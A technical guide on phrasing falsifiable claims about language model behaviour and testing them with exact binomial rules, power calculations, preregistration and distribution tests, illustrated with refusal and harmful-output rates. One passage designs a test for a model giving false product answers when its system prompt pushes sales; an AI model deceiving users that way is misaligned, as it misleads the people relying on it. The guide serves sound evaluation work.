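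The best guide to how wide the claimed range should be is what someone would do with the result. A programmer who wants a model to roll dice in a game wouldn't use the model if 7 came up 40% of the time, so a claim of "at least 40%" is strong enough to serve as a warning, and it is much less likely to be false than "at least 90%".

### Every prompt, the average and most prompts

Many claims cover more than one prompt. "The model refuses harmful requests at least 40% of the time" could mean that this rate holds for every request, for the average over requests, or for most requests. Here are the refusal rates of three imaginary models on the same ten prompts. "Most" means at least six of the ten.

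| Refusal rates | At least 40% on every prompt | At least 40% on average | At least 40% on most prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on five prompts, 0% on five | false | true (50%) | false (5 of 10) |
| 50% on all ten | true | true (50%) | true (10 of 10) |
| 50% on six prompts, 0% on four | false | false (30%) | true (6 of 10) |

The first two models both refuse half the time on average, but the first either always or never refuses a given prompt, while the second refuses each prompt with probability one half. A tester who makes one call per prompt can't reliably tell them apart, because the first model always gives exactly five refusals and five is also the most likely number for the second. Two calls per prompt are enough, because the first model will do the same thing both times on all ten prompts, while the second will do so in only about one in a thousand runs.

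Real models can be close to the first row. Jang and colleagues called gpt-4o 50 times for each of 100 combinations of an imaginary person and a survey question. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same.

A model can have a high average refusal rate and still rarely refuse some harmful requests, as Larsen's data show. He sent 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and collected 20 responses to each, five at each of four temperatures. The model refused in 83.1% of all responses, which fits the claim "at least 80% on average". But for 14.3% of the requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses fell into the same category, so the model refused those requests less than 80% of the time in the sample. In one of the study's examples, the model refused a request for copyrighted content in 2 of 20 responses.

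A tester should be careful with the word "every", since some prompts in a long list are likely to get low counts by chance. If a model refused each of 876 requests with a probability of exactly 80%, about 28 of them would still get 12 or fewer refusals out of 20. Chance is not a plausible explanation for only two refusals out of 20, which has a probability of about 3 in 100 billion at that rate.

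"Most" needs two numbers, such as "on at least 90% of the prompts, the refusal rate is at least 80%". All three versions also need a list of prompts or a population that can be sampled at random. Unlike "harmful requests", "requests that users sent last week" is such a population if the tester has the logs.

Some studies state the quantifier explicitly. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of small models trained on child-scale data, predicted that a certain rate would exceed 50% in all nine training configurations and required a significant result in each, so eight out of nine would not count as success. Gringras predicted near-zero scores for harmful advice in all six models. Three met his registered criterion, and he reported the prediction as "partially supported". A claim about all six can't be partly true, so it would have been clearer to report that it had not passed and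 list each model's results.

### Rewriting four vague claims

"The model is biased towards 7" doesn't specify what an unbiased model would do. If an unbiased model would choose each number from 1 to 10 equally often, any rate above 10% for 7 is a bias, so the running claim of at least 90% is much stronger. A model that answers 7 in 60% of calls would refute the running claim and still be heavily biased. A closer rewrite is "asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 with this exact prompt, the model answers 7 in at least 20% of calls", where 20% is twice the unbiased rate.

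The rewritten claim no longer covers other ranges or suggests a cause. When Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for a number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52%. Someone who thinks the model has several favourite numbers, including 7, would need a different claim.

"It usually refuses" could become "on at least 90% of the prompts in this list, the model fully refuses in at least half of calls". The word "fully" matters because 10.9% of the responses in Larsen's main experiment gave partial help, and counting those as refusals would raise the overall refusal rate from 83.1% to 94%. The new claim no longer covers requests outside the list, including versions reworded to get around the model's training. It also doesn't distinguish prompts by severity, so a request for a poison recipe counts the same as a request for a page of a copyrighted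 novel.

"Its answers are diverse" is harder to make refutable, because people mean several things by it. One refutable version is "asked to name a cat, the model gives different names in two separate calls at least 80% of the time". This reduces a claim about a whole distribution to a claim about a single rate, which a tester can estimate by grouping 200 calls into 100 pairs and counting the pairs that differ. But a model that chose evenly among only five names would still satisfy the claim, with a rate of exactly 80%. The claim also doesn't cover whether the names are original or how varied the suggestions are within a single list.

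"It rarely lies" loses the most meaning when rewritten as a testable claim. Lying involves an intention to deceive, which counting answers can't establish, so the new claim has to be about false statements made when ignorance is an unlikely explanation. It could become "on these 300 questions about a company's products, all of which the model answered correctly in an earlier run with a neutral prompt, it gives false answers in at most 2% of calls on average when the system prompt includes an instruction to maximise sales". This version leaves out intention, misleading answers that are literally true, silence about important facts, and questions to which nobody knows the answer.

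In each case the author should keep the loose sentence next to the refutable one, to avoid confusing the two after a successful run. A run that tested the model on only 300 questions about products does not show that the model rarely lies.

### Conditions that empty a claim

No result counts against the claim "under suitable prompting, the model answers 7 at least 90% of the time". If a prompt gives a rate of 60%, the author can reply that it wasn't suitable. The author can repair the claim by listing the suitable prompts or by limiting the search, as in "at least one of these 20 prompts gives a rate of 90% or more". This last version is false if all 20 rates are clearly below 90%.

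A condition can narrow a claim and still leave it falsifiable if a tester can check the condition without looking at the answers, as with "at temperature 1". But if the only sign that a model understands a question is that it answers as predicted, then adding "when the model understands the question" means that no answer can count against the claim. "When it is working normally" has the same problem if normal working is judged that way, as does "excluding unrepresentative responses" if someone picks out those responses after reading them.

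Words such as "can" and "may" also weaken a claim. "The model can answer 7" means only that the rate is above zero, which no run can refute. "Tends to" is a little better, but it needs a number.

Vague conditions are especially risky because each model call costs little. Camuffo and colleagues warn that researchers could try many prompts until they get the output they want, which they compare to p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant p-value. A critic can likewise search for a prompt on which the claim fails. Fixing the prompts before the run prevents both kinds of search.

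### The record before the run

Preregistration means writing down a prediction and the criteria for judging it before collecting the data. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, did this with dated files, one of which contained a predicted value of 0.435 ± 0.03. The project also stored each file's hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits the file. These records were local, so outsiders have to trust the dates, which a public registry would make unnecessary.

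Gringras publicly registered eight hypotheses before his main run. One was that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between what they tell doctors and what they tell patients, and he ranked the models by safety training beforehand. Across the five models tested, the correlation between rank and gap was 0.10. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, since with five models only a correlation above 0.90 would have been significant. Gringras also found that the data fitted a different explanation better, in which a model starts withholding information once a scenario is severe enough. Because he had registered his hypotheses, readers can see that the original prediction failed and that he thought of the second explanation after seeing the results.

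The registration also lets readers see where he departed from his plan. He had said he would not use pilot data, yet 540 of the 785 scores in the main analysis came from a pilot. The prediction that every model would leave out important information held for all six models in the analysis he ran, but for only five in the analysis he had registered, which excluded empty responses. Another prediction had two criteria. The average score was to be at most 1, and the upper end of its confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true average) at most 1.5. The average was 1.15 and the upper end 1.37, so the result failed the first criterion and met the second.

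A prediction can fail more decisively when the result goes in the opposite direction. The preregistration for *Not One Belief* (2026) predicted that models would state more confidence in their answers after a user tried to mislead them, but their stated confidence fell by 0.17. The paper reports the failure and labels nearly all its other results exploratory.

A good record also covers what happens when something goes wrong. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the internal workings of Google's Gemma models, had four possible verdicts for each prediction, including "falsified", and left a prediction undefined if the data didn't allow the comparison. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) requires a new name for any repair that changes the requests, parsing, scoring or order of calls, so that the old and new results stay separate.

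The whole record for the claim about the number 7 fits on one page. Before the first call to the model, the author fills it in, dates it and stores it where other people can check the date.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loose sentence | "gpt-4o nearly always picks 7." |
| Claim | In calls made as described here, the probability of the outcome 7 is at least 0.90. |
| Model | gpt-4o, with the provider's dated version name |
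| Prompt | "Pick a whole number from 1 to 10. Reply with only the number." No system prompt and no earlier messages. |
| Settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, at most 50 tokens, no reasoning before the answer |
| Sampling | 20 independent requests, one answer each |
| Parser | Remove spaces and a final full stop. If a whole number from 1 to 10 remains, that is the outcome. Anything else is invalid. |
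| Invalid answers | Keep them in the total of 20 and count them as "not 7". |
| Failed calls | Repeat a call only if the provider returns an error and no response. Log every error. |
| Refutation rule | 15 or fewer sevens refute the claim (significance level 5%). |
| Other verdicts | 16 or more sevens: not refuted. Model version changes during the run: no verdict. |
| Not covered | Other wordings, number ranges, settings and versions |
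| Later changes | Any change after the first call makes a new claim, which needs a new record and new calls. |

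## Setting the refutation rule and the number of samples

In the record for the claim about the number 7, the claim is refuted if 20 calls produce 15 or fewer sevens. That cut-off comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when every call has the same chance of producing the outcome and the calls are independent. The rule is sound but weak, because if a model answers 7 only 80% of the time, the rule fails to refute the claim in 63% of runs. A run of 50 calls would detect such a model more often, though the improvement is smaller than one might hope.

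### Finding the cut-off

If the model answers 7 with probability p, the probability of exactly k sevens in N independent calls is

P(k sevens) = N! / (k! × (N − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k).

The claim "at least 90%" allows any p from 0.90 to 1. The tester puts 0.90 into the formula because the rule is most likely to reject a true claim when p is 0.90.

The tester then adds up the probabilities of 0 sevens, 1 seven, 2 sevens and so on, and stops before the total exceeds the significance level. For 50 calls, the totals near that level are as follows.

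| Refute the claim at | Chance of this if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|
| 39 or fewer sevens | 0.9% |
| 40 or fewer | 2.5% |
| 41 or fewer | 5.8% |

With α at 5%, the rule is therefore to refute the claim if there are 40 or fewer sevens. The true error rate is only 2.5%, because counts are whole numbers and raising the cut-off to 41 would push the error rate above 5%. Krishnamoorthy and Peng note in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion* that the error rate of this exact test never exceeds α, whatever the sample size and the claimed rate.

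The function binomtest in SciPy, a free Python library, returns the exact p-value for a count. Under the rule, a p-value of 0.05 or less refutes the claim. Formulas based on the normal curve are a poor substitute in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) demonstrates this for error bars.

The same method works for other claims about a single rate. For "at most 20%", the tester uses a rate of 20% and adds probabilities from the highest count down, starting with 50 sevens out of 50. For "exactly half", very low and very high counts are both evidence against the claim. Krishnamoorthy and Peng compute the p-value by doubling the smaller of the two tails, which is equivalent to allowing 2.5% at each end.

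To calculate the test's power, the tester uses the same formula and keeps the cut-off at 40, but substitutes a rate at which the claim is false. The result is the probability that the test would refute the claim if that were the true rate.

| True rate of sevens | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 50 calls refute the claim | 21% | 56% | 84% | 96% |

So 50 calls will nearly always refute the claim if the model answers 7 only 70% of the time. If the true rate is 80%, they will refute it only slightly more than half the time.

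### Choosing the number of calls

It makes more sense to start with the smallest departure that matters and calculate N from it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating the systems built around models, recommends doing this calculation before commissioning an evaluation and warns against sizing a run to detect a gain too small to change any decision. For a fixed N, the same calculation gives the smallest departure that the run can reliably detect. With 50 calls and the usual target of 80% power, this is about 14 percentage points for the claim about sevens.

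Krishnamoorthy and Peng give an approximate formula for N. For a claimed rate p₀, a true rate p₁, α = 5% and 80% power, it is

N ≈ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)².

For 90% against 80%, this gives 69 calls. They found that the approximation "is not very satisfactory in some situations", and recommend searching with exact probabilities, starting at a small N and increasing it until the power is high enough. The search gives 78 calls. These are the results for three departures from "at least 90%".

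| True rate to detect | Formula | Exact search | Refute at | True error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 25 | 19 or fewer | 3.3% | 81% |
| 80% | 69 | 78 | 65 or fewer | 4.5% | 81% |
| 85% | 253 | 270 | 234 or fewer | 4.7% | 80% |

Halving the departure that a test must detect multiplies the number of calls by three or four. A tester would need about 5,800 calls to detect a true rate of 89%. A tester who cares about a drop to 80% should change two rows of the record, setting the number of independent requests to 78 and the cut-off to 65.

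Published evaluations of language models sometimes include such a calculation. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether models that judge safety changed their verdicts more often than by chance. Given a chance rate of 5%, its formula required 185 items to detect an excess of 5 percentage points and 477 to detect an excess of 3. The study had 200 to 500 items per model, which was enough to detect the larger excess for every model but the smaller one only for GPT-5.4-mini.

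The required N depends heavily on the assumed true rate. In a worked example from the documentation of SAS, a statistics package, an airline wants to refute the claim that at least 30% of its flights arrive late, and expects the true figure to be 20%. With a sample of 119 flights, the power is 80%. If the true figure is 22%, the power falls to 62%, and if it is 18%, the power rises to 92%. A tester who is unsure of the true rate should therefore calculate N for the rate closest to the claimed one that they would still want to detect.

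All of these figures assume that the calls are independent and that the tester fixes N beforehand instead of stopping when the count looks decisive. If the answers are correlated, 78 calls provide less evidence than 78 independent calls would.

### When a larger run has less power

Adding a call can reduce power in larger runs too, as it does between 20 and 21 calls, and 50 is a poor choice of N for the claim about sevens. The test would have had more power with 48 calls and much more with 56.

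| Calls | Refute at | True error rate | Power if the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 39 or fewer | 4.6% | 64% |
| 49 | 39 or fewer | 2.2% | 53% |
| 50 | 40 or fewer | 2.5% | 56% |
| 56 | 46 or fewer | 4.9% | 71% |
| 57 | 46 or fewer | 2.4% | 61% |

As in the smaller runs, power drops when the rule has to tighten to stay within the 5% limit. At 48 calls, nine answers other than 7 refute the claim. From 49 to 56 calls, the rule requires ten, so power drops at 49 and then rises with each extra call as ten such answers become more likely.

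Chernick and Liu described this sawtooth in 2002 and proposed ways for software to handle it. According to *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, researchers have since raised the problem in vaccine studies, agronomy and consumer safety regulation. In the SAS example, the power drops from 80.4% at 119 flights to 76.2% at 122, then rises to 81.2% at 123.

Rounding up the number of calls can therefore lower the power. Running 80 calls instead of the calculated 78, for example, lowers it from 81% to 75%. The power returns to 80% at 83 calls, dips again at 87 and stays above 80% from 89 onwards. A tester who can control the number of valid calls exactly should choose 78 or 79. If some calls might fail without being replaced, 89 plus a margin is safer. To avoid this problem, the R function *samplesizeOnePropExact* checks the power over a window of sample sizes, ten by default.

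### Runs that cannot refute anything

Suppose a tester asks a model for a coin toss five times to test the claim that it answers heads exactly half the time. The most lopsided results are all heads and all tails, and a fair coin gives one or the other with probability 2/32, or 6.25%. No result can therefore refute the claim at a two-sided 5% level. With six tosses the probability falls to 2/64, or 3.1%, so six identical answers refute the claim. The test is still weak, because a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives six identical tosses in only 26% of runs.

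With too few calls, even the most extreme result can't refute the claim. Under a 5% threshold, there are enough calls if that result would have a probability of at most 5% when the true rate is exactly the claimed minimum. For the claim that the model outputs seven at least 90% of the time, the most extreme result is no sevens. At a true rate of 90%, this has a probability of 10% with one call and 1% with two, so the minimum is two calls. For "at least 10%", the minimum is 29.

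A run can be too small to test one of the limits of a claimed range. If the claim is that a model answers 7 "between 85% and 95%" of the time and the run has 50 calls, a low count can refute the lower limit, but no count can refute the upper one. Even 50 sevens out of 50 would occur in 7.7% of runs if the true rate were exactly 95%, which is too often to count as a refutation. Testing the upper limit takes at least 59 calls. It would be misleading to report that 50 calls "did not refute" this range without adding that a model that always answers 7 was certain to pass.

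### Claims about rare outputs

One instance of X refutes the claim "the model never says X", but the tester has to find it. If X appears in a call with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N calls is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 63% after 1,000 calls and reaches 95% after 2,995.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses the rule of thumb that with n samples, any rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. This is slightly too strong. At a rate of exactly 1/n, about 37% of runs of n samples contain no instance, and the rate must fall below about 0.7/n before more than half of them do.

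An empty run can also refute a claim, as 299 calls without an X do for "at least 1%". Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, gives the general rule for a claimed minimum rate ε:

N ≥ log α / log(1 − ε).

For "at least 1 in 1,000", this again gives 2,995. The two questions have the same answer because both depend on how often a model with that rate would produce an empty run. Chang stresses that an empty run supports only the claim that the rate is below ε, not that it is zero.

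A tester who finds no failures can therefore report an upper limit on the failure rate instead of zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut for surgeons who hadn't yet seen a complication. If n patients have had none and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact calculation to sets of prompts that test whether a model produces harmful output. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known set, leads to a harmful answer, the upper limit is 0.57%, or one in 174.

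A result of "0 harmful outputs" supports a much weaker claim than it seems to on its own. Kaur treats prompts as independent draws and calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful output would produce none in a test.

| True rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
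| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Such sets give useful information about harms that occur 1% of the time but almost none about harms that occur once in 100,000. To show with 80% power that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, which is more than any of these sets contains.

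A different mistake, made with "at most" claims, is to treat a single hit as a refutation. If the claim is that X appears in at most 1 in 1,000 calls, and the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, then the claim is true and we should still expect some hits. The number of hits needed to refute the claim grows with the number of calls.

| Calls | Hits needed to refute "at most 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| up to 51 | 1 |
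| 52 to 355 | 2 |
| 356 to 818 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4 |

With 1,000 calls, a model at the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000 gives three or more hits in 8.0% of runs and four or more in 1.9%, so the rule must require at least four hits to refute the claim. This rule detects a rate of 5 in 1,000 in 74% of runs, but a rate of 2 in 1,000 in only 14%.

A single harmful answer can be evidence for the lower of two harm rates. Kaur compares rates of 1% and 0.5%. At 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so a run with exactly one favours 0.5% by about 7 to 1. A run with none favours 0.5% by about 14 to 1. If "unsafe" means a rate of 1%, it would be odd to call one harmful answer in 520 proof that the model is unsafe.

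*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as out of reach for plain sampling. At the upper end of that range, this depends partly on budget. Refuting "at least 1 in 100,000" takes about 300,000 calls in which the behaviour never appears, and the study of scaling laws drew around 500 million samples for a single mathematics benchmark. For a rate of 1 in a billion, the number of calls rises to 3 billion. These rates still matter because behaviour that nobody saw during development can become prominent once a model is used on an enormous scale, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

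*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling method that can help by periodically shifting samples towards unfinished responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. The method estimates this likelihood from the model's internal activity, so a tester who can only send requests through a company's interface can't use it. It also produces weighted samples, so the binomial rules above don't apply to its raw counts.

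### Choosing the significance level

So far α has been 5%, which Fisher himself considered arbitrary but convenient. Neyman wrote in 1957 that the level should depend on the circumstances of each problem (quoted with approval in Lakens, 2019). When a group of researchers proposed 0.005 as a new general threshold, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) replied in *Justify your alpha* that researchers should instead justify whatever level they choose.

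One way to justify a refutation rule is to compare how serious its two possible errors are: rejecting a true claim and failing to reject a false one. In *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012) first fix the smallest departure that matters. They then choose the α that minimizes the average of the two error rates, weighted by seriousness if one error is worse. Here are the options for 50 calls when the departure that matters is a true rate of 80%.

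| Refute at | False refutation (true rate 90%) | Missed departure (true rate 80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | 0.9% | 58.4% | 29.6% |
| 40 or fewer | 2.5% | 44.4% | 23.4% |
| 41 or fewer | 5.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |
| 42 or fewer | 12.2% | 19.0% | 15.6% |
| 43 or fewer | 23.0% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 44 or fewer | 38.4% | 4.8% | 21.6% |

If a false refutation and a miss are equally bad, the best cut-off is 42. The conventional cut-off of 40 is best only if a false refutation is roughly four to nine times as bad as a miss, and few people who write "α = 0.05" in a protocol have made that judgement. If a miss is four times as bad as a false refutation, the best cut-off is 44, which would reject a true claim in up to 38% of runs. Hardly anyone would accept a refutation from a test with that error rate, so it is sensible to make more calls. About 140 calls would bring both error rates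 down to around 5%.

The calculation also assumes that 90% and 80% are equally plausible beforehand. Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, show that the best significance level depends most on how often the effects researchers look for are real. For the costs they considered, 0.005 was better than 0.05 when fewer than about 10% of the effects were real, and 0.05 was better above about 40%. Here, a false claim corresponds to a real effect. Suppose a tester checks 100 claims of "at least 90%", of which 90 are exactly true and 10 have a true rate of 80%. With 50 calls each, about 28% of the refutations will be wrong if the cut-off is 40, and about 58% if it is 42.

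In safety testing, the choice of which claim to try to refute matters because α limits only the risk of rejecting that claim when it is true. If the claim is "harmful answers appear at most 1% of the time", a small α protects the developer against a false alarm. It protects the public instead when the claim is "harmful answers appear at least 1% of the time", since refuting that claim means declaring the model safer than that. Lowering α from 5% to 1% then raises the number of calls needed to refute the claim, with no harmful answers among them, from 299 to 459.

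Kaur derives the required strength of evidence directly from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. To justify deployment, a record with no harmful outputs must then be at least 100 times as probable for the safe model as for the unsafe one. If the unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% and the safe one 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts. At a tenth of those rates it takes 9,204 prompts, and at a hundredth it takes 92,097.

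Very large runs need a stricter level for another reason. Suppose 2,000 calls give 1,775 sevens, or 88.75%. The p-value for "at least 90%" is just under 4%, so the rule rejects the claim at the 5% level. But if the alternative that matters is 80%, this result is more than 10²² times as probable at a rate of 90% as at 80%. *Justify Your Alpha*, a primer on choosing the level, calls this Lindley's paradox and suggests lowering the level as the sample grows. If a shortfall of one or two points doesn't matter to the person making the claim, it seems clearer to write "at least 88%" instead.

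### Requiring a second run

Instead of tightening α, a protocol can require a second run to confirm a refutation, but this works badly when the runs are small. If the true rate is 80%, two testers who each make 50 calls with a cut-off of 40 will both refute the claim in 31% of cases and disagree in 49%. A failed replication is then no reason to doubt the original refutation. A stricter α makes agreement even rarer. Miller and Ulrich give an example from ordinary experiments in which moving from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers the chance of a successful replication from 76% to 54%.

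When both runs have to refute the claim, each can use a looser rule. With a cut-off of 42 in each run of 50, both runs will wrongly reject a true claim at most 1.5% of the time, and both will detect a rate of 80% in 66% of cases. A single run of 100 calls with a cut-off of 82 has a lower error rate (1.0%) and higher power (73%), so splitting the calls is less effective if the only aim is to protect against chance.

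A second run is worthwhile when the tester is worried about errors that aren't due to chance, such as a faulty parser, a wrong setting or a temporary problem at the provider. No significance level, however strict, protects against these. A different tester may well expose them by repeating the test on another day, working from the written claim with new code. A second run is advisable when acting on a refutation would take substantial resources, or when the refutation would contradict a good deal of earlier evidence. The record should state before the first call whether there will be a second run, how large it will be and what happens if the two results disagree.

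## Testing the shape of a whole distribution

The binomial rule tests one rate, but the claim "asked for a number from 1 to 10, the model gives each number with probability 0.1" covers ten. If a tester runs a binomial test on each rate, and each test has a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim, at least one will reject it in roughly 40% of runs. A simpler method is to reduce all the counts to a single figure for how far the sample is from the claim, then calculate how large that figure gets by chance.

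Taken literally, a claim that each of ten answers has probability 0.1 leaves no probability for invalid answers, so a single invalid answer refutes it. It is usually better to restrict the claim to valid answers and make a separate claim about how often answers are invalid.

### Counts in categories

The standard figure is Pearson's chi-square statistic. For each outcome, take the difference between the observed count O and the count E that the claim leads one to expect, square it, divide by E, and add up the results:

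X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Suppose that in 50 calls the model returns the numbers 1 to 10 with counts of 3, 4, 6, 5, 4, 5, 12, 6, 3 and 2. Each expected count is 5, and X² is 14.0. The tester compares this with the chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of outcomes, because nine of the counts determine the tenth). If the claim is true, X² is 14.0 or more in about 12% of runs, so the result doesn't refute the claim at the 5% level.

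However, a binomial test of the number 7 alone would give a p-value of 0.3% for the 12 sevens. The chi-square test has some power against every kind of departure, so it has less power to detect a single favourite number than a test designed for that purpose. Someone who suspects before the run that 7 will be too frequent should test that number alone. The chi-square test also ignores the numerical order of the outcomes, so an excess of nines and tens counts the same as an excess of twos and sevens.

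The chi-square test's p-value is an approximation that fails when expected counts are small, and textbooks commonly advise an expected count of at least 5 for every outcome. Suppose we test the claim that a model refuses 1% of calls, and it refuses 2 of 20. The expected number of refusals is 0.2, X² is 16.4, and the chi-square table gives a p-value of 0.005%. The exact probability of two or more refusals is 1.7%, over 300 times as large.

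The exact multinomial test avoids the approximation. If the claim gives the outcomes probabilities p₁ to p_k, the probability of the counts n₁ to n_k is

N! / (n₁! × … × n_k!) × p₁^n₁ × … × p_k^n_k.

The p-value is the total probability of all sets of counts that are no more probable than the observed set. This test ignores the order of the outcomes too, and it treats a result as extreme merely because it is improbable, which is not always what the tester cares about. It can also require a lot of computation, since 50 calls with ten possible outcomes can produce 12.6 billion sets of counts. In practice, a computer can instead simulate 10,000 runs from the claimed distribution and count how many have a statistic at least as extreme as the real one. Simulation gives a sound p-value for any statistic, provided that the claim names one complete distribution.

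### Numbers in order

When the outcomes are numbers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses their order. Its statistic D is the largest gap, over all values x, between the observed and predicted shares of answers that are x or less. Small departures from the claim add up in D when they go in the same direction and cancel when they alternate. Here are two imaginary runs of 200 calls, tested against the claim that the numbers from 1 to 10 are equally likely.

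| Result | Chi-square p-value | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 appear 16 times each, 6 to 10 appear 24 times each | 53% | 3.7% |
| Odd numbers appear 28 times each, even numbers 12 times each | 0.02% | 91% |

A tester who expects a model to favour high numbers should use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and one who expects favourite numbers should use chi-square.

The usual formula for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value assumes that the quantity is continuous, so ties never happen. For discrete outcomes it gives p-values that are too high, including both of those in the table. The error is largest when there are only two outcomes. If a coin lands heads 15 times in 20, D is 0.25 and the standard p-value is about 14%, but the exact binomial p-value is 4.1%. Because the p-values are too high, the tester will reject true claims less often than intended and miss more false ones. Simulating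 from the claimed distribution also solves this problem.

The test can also be applied to text by measuring a numerical feature of it. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and scored each text on features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. They compared the scores from different models with the two-sample version of the test, which measures the largest gap between the two samples' distributions, and found that simple features were enough to tell models apart. They wrongly describe the p-value as the probability that the two distributions are the same. They also combine the p-values for several features with Fisher's method, which requires independent p-values, but features of the same texts are often correlated.

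### Distance from the claim and distance due to chance

The statistics so far depend on the number of calls and are hard to interpret as the size of a discrepancy. Total variation distance has a fixed scale, but computing it between a sample and the claim does not give the distance between the model and the claim.

Suppose a perfect sampler draws 100 times uniformly from the numbers 1 to 100. The total variation distance of the sample from uniform equals the total shortfall of the numbers that came up too rarely. Each number should appear once on average, so it falls short only if it never appears, and then by 0.01. The probability that a given number never appears is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The expected distance is therefore about 100 × 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.37, even though the sampler is perfect.

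| Draws from 1 to 100 | Expected distance of a perfect sampler |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |

So a perfect sampler tested with 100 calls will look worse than a clearly biased one tested with 10,000. To correct for this, Arabi and colleagues report excess distance, which is the measured distance minus the distance expected of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. They estimate the expected distance by simulation. An excess of zero means the model sampled as well as a perfect sampler would.

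Excess distance makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't estimate the model's true distance. A model that always answers 42 is 0.99 away from uniform however many calls the tester makes. With 100 calls, its excess distance is only 0.62, because the correction subtracts noise that this model doesn't have. The tester also needs a cut-off for deciding when the claim is refuted. With 100 draws from 1 to 100, a perfect sampler's distance usually falls between 0.30 and 0.43, so an excess of 0.03 is no evidence against the claim that a model is uniform. The tester can take the cut-off from the simulations that produced the average, since they also show this spread.

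### Counting coincidences

Twenty draws from 1 to 100 are too few for chi-square tables, since every expected count is 0.2, but they are enough to show whether the same answer keeps coming back. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, and the probability that a pair matches is the sum of the squared outcome probabilities. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016) explain in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* that this sum is smallest when the distribution is uniform. For a uniform distribution over 1 to 100, the sum is 0.01, so twenty draws should give about 1.9 matching pairs. A model that returns 42 in 78% of calls, as gpt-4o did in the experiment by Jang and colleagues, should give more than 115.

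If the claim of uniformity is true, five or more matching pairs occur in 4.5% of runs, so that is the significance level of the rule "five or more pairs refute the claim". The rule is equivalent to a chi-square test, because X² for 20 draws from 1 to 100 is always 80 plus ten times the number of matching pairs. The only difference is the p-value, which the chi-square table gives as 2.0% for five pairs, less than half the true 4.5%.

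Counting matching pairs detects concentration well but doesn't show which answers are common. A model that picks evenly from 101 to 200 when asked for a number from 1 to 100 will therefore pass unless the parser marks those answers as invalid. A model can also produce too few matching pairs. If it writes 50 numbers in one response and avoids repeats, the list may contain no matching pairs, which would happen in only about 3 in 10 million uniform samples. To catch this, the tester also needs a lower cut-off.

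How many calls does such a test need? Suppose a model uses only 50 of the 100 numbers, each equally often, so that its distance from uniform is 0.5. The 20-call rule refutes uniformity in 31% of runs. Around 45 calls, with a cut-off to match, raise this to about 80%. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the general result for a test that must distinguish a uniform distribution over k outcomes from every distribution at least ε away. The number of samples has to be on the order of

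√k / ε²,

and counting coincidences achieves this. An earlier analysis of the same test had shown only that √k/ε⁴ was enough, which is 100 times as many when ε is 0.1. *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020) adds that one such test can be made highly reliable, where earlier guarantees had required several tests in parallel.

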